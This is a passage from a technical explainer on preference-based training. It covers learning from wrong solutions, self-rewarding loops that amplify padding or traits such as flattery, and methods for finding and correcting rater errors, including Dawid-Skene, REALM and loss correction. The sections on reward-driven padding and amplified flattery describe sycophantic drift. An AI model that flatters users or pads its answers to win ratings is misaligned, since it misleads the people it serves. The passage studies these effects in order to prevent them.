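| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

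(The paper gives 56.7 percent for the starting model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Training on solutions with wrong answers produced most of the improvement that training on correct ones did. Most of the remaining gap came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, where the model solved nine instead of twelve. Shuffling the steps in the solutions removed nearly all of the improvement, and replacing the steps left the model worse than before training.

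Checking final answers would have ranked these datasets in the wrong order. The team shuffled, deleted and replaced only the reasoning steps, leaving the write-up with the correct final answer intact. The check would therefore accept all the solutions with altered reasoning and reject all those with wrong answers, even though the solutions with wrong answers were much better training examples.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, obtained a similar result with several families of models. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate models on each group. The models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7 percent of the mathematics accuracy of the models trained on correct ones, and 94.7 percent of their improvement over the starting models. The wrong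 group had 16 percent more examples, which may have helped slightly. Wrong solutions also probably came more often from hard problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mistakes.

Yu and colleagues tested one student model on the same problems it had seen solved wrongly in training. Its accuracy rose from 13.1 to 34.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent when it was trained on correct solutions. Instead of simply memorising the mistakes, it had apparently learned to work step by step and check its progress, which let it solve problems that its examples had got wrong.

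Failed attempts helped less as the number of correct ones grew. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five wrong ones for each raised a small model's average accuracy from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. This also increased the total amount of data, so the test shows that adding failed attempts helps, but not that it helps as much as adding more correct ones.

These results apply to long reasoning, where a solution can contain many good steps and one mistake that makes the final answer wrong. They don't justify accepting a wrong answer to the egg question, because that answer is little more than a number.

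### When a model's top-ranked answers become its next examples

Developers can also let a model write its own examples. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a reward model or the model itself ranks them, and the top ones become demonstrations for the next round of training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model judged its own answers over three rounds. It got better at following instructions and at judging, but its answers got longer. The paper calls the results preliminary and notes that longer answers tend to get higher quality ratings.

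A made-up example shows how a leaning could grow. Suppose that 30 percent of a model's answers contain padding that makes them neither better nor worse. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model chooses one. If only one of them is padded, the reward model chooses it with probability q. If p is the share of padded answers in one round, the share among the chosen answers is:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

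The first term covers pairs in which both answers are padded, and the second covers pairs in which only one is. We assume that the next model's answers are padded exactly as often as the examples it is trained on.

| Reward model chooses the padded answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no leaning) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% of the time | 30% | 34% | 39% | 43% |
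| 80% of the time | 30% | 43% | 57% | 72% |

Padding spreads in this example even though the reward model never changes, because the same bias toward padded answers applies in every round and each round starts with a larger share of them. If half of each round's examples came from the original set, in which 30 percent of answers are padded, the bottom row would be 36, 40 and 42 percent, and padding would eventually level off at about 45 percent.

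Theory supports the general pattern. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated selection raises average reward while variation in reward collapses, and that reusing real data can keep the process stable. It leaves the growth of biases to future work. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a model that scores answers by the probability it already assigns them. Each round shifts probability towards the answers that were already most likely, whether or not they are better.

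In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or flattery, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Without any ranking, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answering prompts, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. Traits also rarely grew when the models answered prompts, and in one case where a trait did, adding two examples to the 24 that had introduced it made it fade instead.

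The result changed when the team used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the latest model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original.

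Roe and colleagues built the preference into the experiment by always favouring the latest model's answers, instead of using a judge with a measured bias. Their results show that a consistent preference can amplify a trait, but not how strong a real judge's bias would have to be to do so.

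## Finding and correcting ranking errors

Developers can deal with wrong comparisons while raters are labelling, before training, in the training loss, or after fitting the reward. Nearly all the remedies work by finding labels that conflict with other labels. This removes random errors well, but it can make errors shared by most raters harder to see.

### While collecting labels

The simplest remedy is to ask more people, since a majority of independent raters is right more often than a single one. Developers can save money by requesting extra labels only when needed. Suppose two raters, each right 70 percent of the time, label every pair, and a third joins only when they disagree. They disagree on 42 percent of pairs, so each pair needs 2.42 labels on average instead of three. The result is the same as a majority vote of three, which ranks 78 percent of pairs correctly.

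Developers can also mix in pairs whose answer they already know. Suppose they give each rater 20 such pairs and drop anyone who gets fewer than 14 right. Someone clicking at random passes about 6 percent of the time, and a rater with 90 percent accuracy almost always passes. But a rater with 70 percent accuracy, whose labels would have been useful in a vote, fails 39 percent of the time.

Known pairs tend to have obvious answers, so they are better at catching inattention than bias. To detect a bias, developers have to build pairs in which the wrong answer has the feature they suspect raters favor. An example is the confident 16-minute egg recipe paired with the plainer six-minute one. A rater who passes the ordinary pairs but fails pairs like this one probably favors confident answers. This method works only for features someone has already thought of.

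### Graded preferences

A label that records only the winner doesn't show whether it was much better or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of compared answers, use seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (significantly better). Developers have mostly added such levels to the Bradley-Terry loss using numbers they chose themselves. For Llama 2, for example, Meta tried requiring an extra reward gap of 3, 2, 1 or 0, depending on the strength of the preference.

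Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data. Their model places cut-points ζ along the scale of reward differences. If d is the difference between two answers' rewards and ζₖ is the cut-point just above level k, then:

P(level k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ζₖ − d)))

Suppose the cut-points are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and answer A's reward is 2 higher than B's. The model then gives a 27 percent chance of the label +3, 35 percent of +2, 20 percent of +1, 11 percent of a tie and 8 percent of some preference for B. If the rater chooses +1, fitting the model to that label lowers the difference towards 1, whereas an ordinary "A is better" label would raise it.

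The best version of the method beat all three older methods in seven of twelve comparisons, which covered three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, so its advantage in accuracy is modest. On one benchmark, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry fit, and the average reward gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of the drop in the reward gap may only be a change of scale, because the method penalises large cut-points, which also keeps the rewards small.

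Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the training labels in two ways and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners.

| Share of labels changed | Moved one level up or down | Replaced by a random level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every label by one level did no visible harm. The direction of each shift was random, so the noise did not favour any feature, although the team calls it systematic. The shifts never reversed a preference, because a label of +1, for example, becomes either +2 or a tie. Random replacement is harsher, but because only three of the seven levels point the wrong way, replacing 25 percent of the labels reverses about 11 percent of clear preferences. Accuracy was higher with all labels shifted than with three quarters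 of them shifted, which suggests that chance alone can change these results by several points.

Neither test covers a rater who scores long answers one level too high. The cut-points are the same for every pair, so they cannot correct this error, and the extra level would reward length.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

After collecting labels, developers can use agreement between raters to decide which raters to trust. The standard method, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the raters' accuracy.

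Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy each label the same ten pairs. All three agree on four pairs, Cy is outvoted on four, Ada on one and Bo on one. A simplified version of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice as the right answer for each pair.
2. Compare each rater with those answers. Ada and Bo each match nine of ten, and Cy matches six, so their estimated accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6.
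3. Use these accuracies to recalculate how likely each answer is. On the pair where Bo and Cy outvoted Ada, the evidence for their answer is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, and the evidence for Ada's is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036. The majority is right with probability 0.054/0.090, or 60 percent.
4. Re-estimate each rater's accuracy, counting each answer by its probability. Ada and Bo drop to 0.89 and Cy to 0.52.
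5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Cy's accuracy settles at 0.50, no better than guessing, so the method treats the answer as unknown when Ada and Bo disagree. A majority vote would have let Cy decide. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can also detect a rater who usually picks whichever answer is on the left.

#### REALM

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid this by estimating the raters' reliability while they train the language model. Each rater i has an expertise value βᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method assumes that:

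P(rater i gives label y) = βᵢ × (model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

K is the number of possible labels, so the last term represents a random guess. The training algorithm adjusts the model and all the βᵢ together. Suppose a rater chooses one of two labels, and the model gives that label a probability of 5 percent. If the rater's β is 0.9, the label has 47 percent of its normal effect on the model's update. If β is 0.1, it has about 1 percent.

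The team tested REALM on four datasets with real human labels. The table shows test accuracy in percent for a 250-million-parameter model.

| Dataset | One label each: ordinary training | One label each: REALM | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
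| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM's largest gain, 7.7 points, came on personal attacks with one label per comment. When every label was available, Dawid and Skene's older method achieved most of the same improvement. REALM made almost no difference on the emotions dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, which supports the explanation that its gains come from telling good raters from bad ones.

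Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the correct labels, such as 150 of each for personal attacks, which made the task easier. An ordinary pool would contain more people in between, so the method's gains would probably be smaller. The method also struggles to estimate expertise when there are only two options, as in a pairwise comparison. On one simulated two-option task, a rater who was right 90 percent of the time got an expertise estimate (β) of 0.28. The method still improved accuracy on the two real datasets with two labels, but the team did not test it on reward models.

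#### Demonstrators' skill without labels

REALM adapts an idea from ILEED (Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators), a robot-learning method that Beliaev and colleagues introduced in 2022. ILEED treats each recorded action as a mixture of what a good policy would do and a random action. It estimates the policy and the demonstrators' skill together, from recordings labeled only with who made them. If Ana's actions fit the learned policy and Ben's look erratic, Ben gets a lower skill estimate and his recordings influence the policy less.

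This means nobody has to rank the operators. But weak operators do not always act at random. If most drivers brake late, the method counts late braking as skill because it is predictable, and treats the one driver who brakes in good time as erratic.

### Correcting the loss

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it without finding out which ones. Let L be the ordinary loss for a comparison as labelled, L′ the loss with the label reversed, and e the share of labels that random slips have flipped. The corrected loss is:

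((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose run A should have won, and write L_A and L_B for the losses when the label names A or B. The label names A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average corrected loss is:

[(1 − e)((1 − e)L_A − eL_B) + e((1 − e)L_B − eL_A)] / (1 − 2e)

The L_B terms cancel, and the L_A terms add up to ((1 − e)² − e²)L_A, which equals (1 − 2e)L_A. Dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L_A, the loss from a correct label.

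In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) correct the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) to account for wrong labels. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of policy parameters, n is the number of comparisons and e is the probability that a label is flipped. In their tests on film reviews and on helpfulness and harmlessness labels, wrong labels harmed the corrected method less than ordinary DPO.

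The correction is exact only on average. With e at 0.15 and returns of 3 and 1 for runs A and B, the corrected loss is −0.30 when A is labelled better and 2.56 when B is. Over many labels, the loss averages to the correct value of 0.13. But if each pair has only one label, a flexible network can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and lower the loss without limit by widening the gap between the returns in each pair. Developers therefore need to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

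A wrong estimate of e also causes problems. The next table uses the earlier case, in which the true gap is 3, slips flip 15 percent of labels, and the better run wins 81.7 percent of recorded comparisons.

| Assumed e | Corrected win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.7% | 1.49 |
| 10% | 89.6% | 2.15 |
| 15% | 95.3% | 3.00 |
| 18% | 99.5% | 5.29 |
| 20% | Above 100% | No limit |

It is safer to guess the error rate too low than too high. A low guess leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which is no worse than making no correction, but a guess only five points too high makes the gap grow without limit. Estimates based on disagreement between independent raters tend to be too high, because people also disagree about close pairs without anyone making a mistake.

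Even with the right e, the correction changes the size of a gap but not its direction, so it cannot undo Mia's consistent preference for fast pouring.

### Methods that do not need a single error rate

#### Comparing with the whole preferred set

An alternative is to learn from sets of runs instead of fitting individual comparisons. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) splits the pairs into a set of winners and a set of losers. Its method, SARA, trains a network to summarise a set of runs as a list of numbers. Each round randomly halves both sets and adjusts the network so that the two winning halves get similar summaries and the losing halves get different ones. A run's reward at each moment is the similarity between the run so far and the summary of all the winners. One mislabelled run has little effect because it is a small part of the set.

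The team flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent of human labels for six simulated robot tasks. On one Hopper dataset, SARA scored 84.7, 83.7, 82.9 and 65.8 at these four error rates, while Preference Transformer, a method based on the Bradley-Terry model, scored 74.5, 86.3, 49.8 and 58.7. Across all 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA won 16 and led by an average of 5.5 points. The team calls this lead statistically significant, but the test counts four error rates on the same task as separate evidence, so it probably overstates the certainty.

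SARA did not always score highest with clean labels. On a Hopper dataset with many expert runs, it scored 80.5, compared with 108.1 for the best rival. Rajaram and colleagues recommend it mainly for unreliable raters. Splitting the pairs into winners and losers also discards information, because a mediocre run that beat a terrible one is grouped with the winners, and a good run that lost to an excellent one is grouped with the losers. If raters consistently favour fast runs, speed becomes one of the traits the winners share.

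#### Optimal transport

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the source of the SHP noise audit, also proposes SelectiveRM, a method for leaving out suspicious labels during training. SelectiveRM pairs labelled answers with the reward model's predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch in a pair is larger if the two answers differ in meaning or if the label differs from the predicted score. SelectiveRM may leave a fixed share of the labels unpaired, and these do not affect that training step.

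Suppose ten answers have nearly the same meaning, and raters marked eight good and two bad. If the model predicts that all ten are good, pairing the two bad labels with its predictions adds a large penalty. If SelectiveRM is set to skip 20 percent of the labels, it skips those two. The best share to skip was close to the share of wrong labels, so developers still need a rough estimate of the error rate.

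In tests with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM had a squared prediction error 24 percent lower than ordinary training on HelpSteer, at 0.063, and 36 percent lower on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 0.057. The best rival methods achieved much of the same improvement, with errors of 0.066 and 0.062. Language models trained with the resulting rewards also gave safer answers, according to an AI judge. For one model, the score on a test of harmful requests rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

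According to its own paper, SelectiveRM may fail when errors form a regular pattern. For example, if raters mark eight out of ten padded answers as good, the two labels that SelectiveRM skips could be the only correct ones.

#### Mixtures for raters who disagree

Raters may disagree because they want different things, but the remedies so far treat disagreement as error. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward functions that share their early layers. For each run, a small network sets each function's weight, and the final reward is the weighted average of their outputs. One function might reward a robot for staying balanced and another for moving forward quickly.

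With labels from 100 crowd workers, policies trained on this mixture averaged 84.3 on six locomotion tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one reward function. The difference almost disappeared when Yuan and colleagues used only ten workers but the same number of comparisons. This suggests that the mixture scored higher because it helped with varied opinions, not only because it had more parameters. When the team flipped another 30 percent of the labels, the mixture kept 88 percent of its original score, compared with 74 percent for the single function.

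The mixture's weights depend on the run, not on who labelled it, so if two raters disagree about the same pair, the model gives the same answer for both. It can learn that balance matters more in some runs and speed in others, but it cannot learn separate reward functions for judges who like fast pouring and judges who hate splashes without a record of who gave each label.

### Keeping several possible rewards

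A set of comparisons usually fits many reward functions, and ordinary training picks one. Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020 as an extension of T-REX, keeps a whole range of them. It gives each candidate set of weights w a probability:

P(w given the comparisons) ∝ P(w) × P(the comparisons given w)

The last term is the Bradley-Terry probability of all the recorded labels. Calculating it thousands of times for a full neural network would be slow, so Bayesian REX first trains a network to describe each state with a short list of features, then keeps that network fixed and samples only the weights on the features.

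Disagreement among the samples shows where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain. Suppose 100 sampled reward functions all give a robot arm about 3 points for reaching its target, but disagree about fast joint movement, which hardly varied in the demonstrations. A policy that spins the arm scores 40 points under 60 of the functions and −40 points under the other 40. Its average is 8, so a learner that maximises the average would spin the arm. A cautious learner that judges each policy by its worst 5 percent of samples would score spinning at −40 and reaching at about 3, so it would reach for the target.

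A cautious learner may avoid behaviour much better than the demonstrations, because that behaviour is also unfamiliar. Developers can reduce this problem by showing judges the behaviour on which the samples differ. For example, one comparison between a spinning arm and a reaching one would remove most of the doubt.

But wide agreement among the samples does not mean they are right. With Mia's ranking, for example, all of them would favour the fast pour.

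### When most judges share the error

Suppose three raters compare 100 pairs of answers. On 70 of them, all three choose the better answer. On the other 30, two raters choose the worse answer because of its padding, while the third chooses correctly.

| Rater | True accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 100% |
| Second | 70% | 100% |
| Third | 100% | 70% |

The method's estimates reverse the raters' actual reliability. It assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it treats the agreement between the first two as strong evidence that they are right. Repeating the steps doesn't change the estimates, because they already fit the majority's answers.

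If the developer now replaces the third rater with someone who agrees with the other two, average agreement between raters rises from 80 to 100 percent. The labels look more reliable, but the change removes the third rater's disagreements, which were the last evidence of the error.

Correcting such a majority requires information from another source. One of REALM's simulations shows that this is possible. Three raters answered two-option questions about everyday physics. One was right 90 percent of the time and the other two 10 percent of the time, so 63 percent of the labels were wrong. When trained on these labels, a language model with 780 million parameters scored 26.3 percent without REALM and 76.5 percent with it, close to the 77.8 percent it reached with correct labels.

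The labels alone favoured the two bad raters, so the correction probably came from the model's existing knowledge of physics. The correction also depended on how quickly the expertise values adapted during training. A smaller model scored 65.7 percent when they adapted quickly, but only about 42 percent when they adapted more slowly. Existing knowledge would not help if the model already shared the raters' bias.

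#### Delayed outcomes

Outcomes observed after a rating can provide a more independent check on it. Developers could ask users a week later whether a repair worked, or test whether a program still runs after a month. OpenAI's thumbs ratings for GPT-4o, by contrast, recorded only how users felt at the time.

To check whether raters favor longer answers, a developer could split the pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had the better outcome. Suppose raters agree with the outcome in 95 percent of 100 pairs where the longer answer did better, but in only 60 percent of 100 pairs where the shorter one did. That 35-point difference is far too large to be chance. The check can work even if the outcome is sometimes wrong. If the outcome favored the wrong answer a fifth of the time, regardless of length, the raters' agreement with it would fall to 84 and 49 percent, but the difference would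 still be 35 points.

Outcome data can also be biased. Users who follow up may be the ones whose repair failed, and a patient's recovery depends on the illness as well as the surgeon. Checking rankings against outcomes is useful when errors in the outcome data have a different cause from the raters' errors.

#### A differently chosen panel

Many judgments, such as whether a story is moving, have no later outcome to check them against. A second panel of raters can help, but only if it differs from the first in whatever might be causing the error. Hiring more people from the same website would probably reproduce the bias. If developers suspect raters are rushing, they can pay the second panel by the hour. If they suspect formatting matters, they can show the second panel plain text, and if they suspect raters miss factual mistakes, they can hire specialists with time to look things up.

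The second panel can reveal a large difference by labeling only a few hundred pairs, especially if the developer picks pairs in which the suspected feature would favor the answer that is probably worse. Someone can settle a disagreement about a fact by looking it up, but if the panels disagree about whether a masked slur is better than a quoted one, the developer has to decide whose view the label was meant to record.
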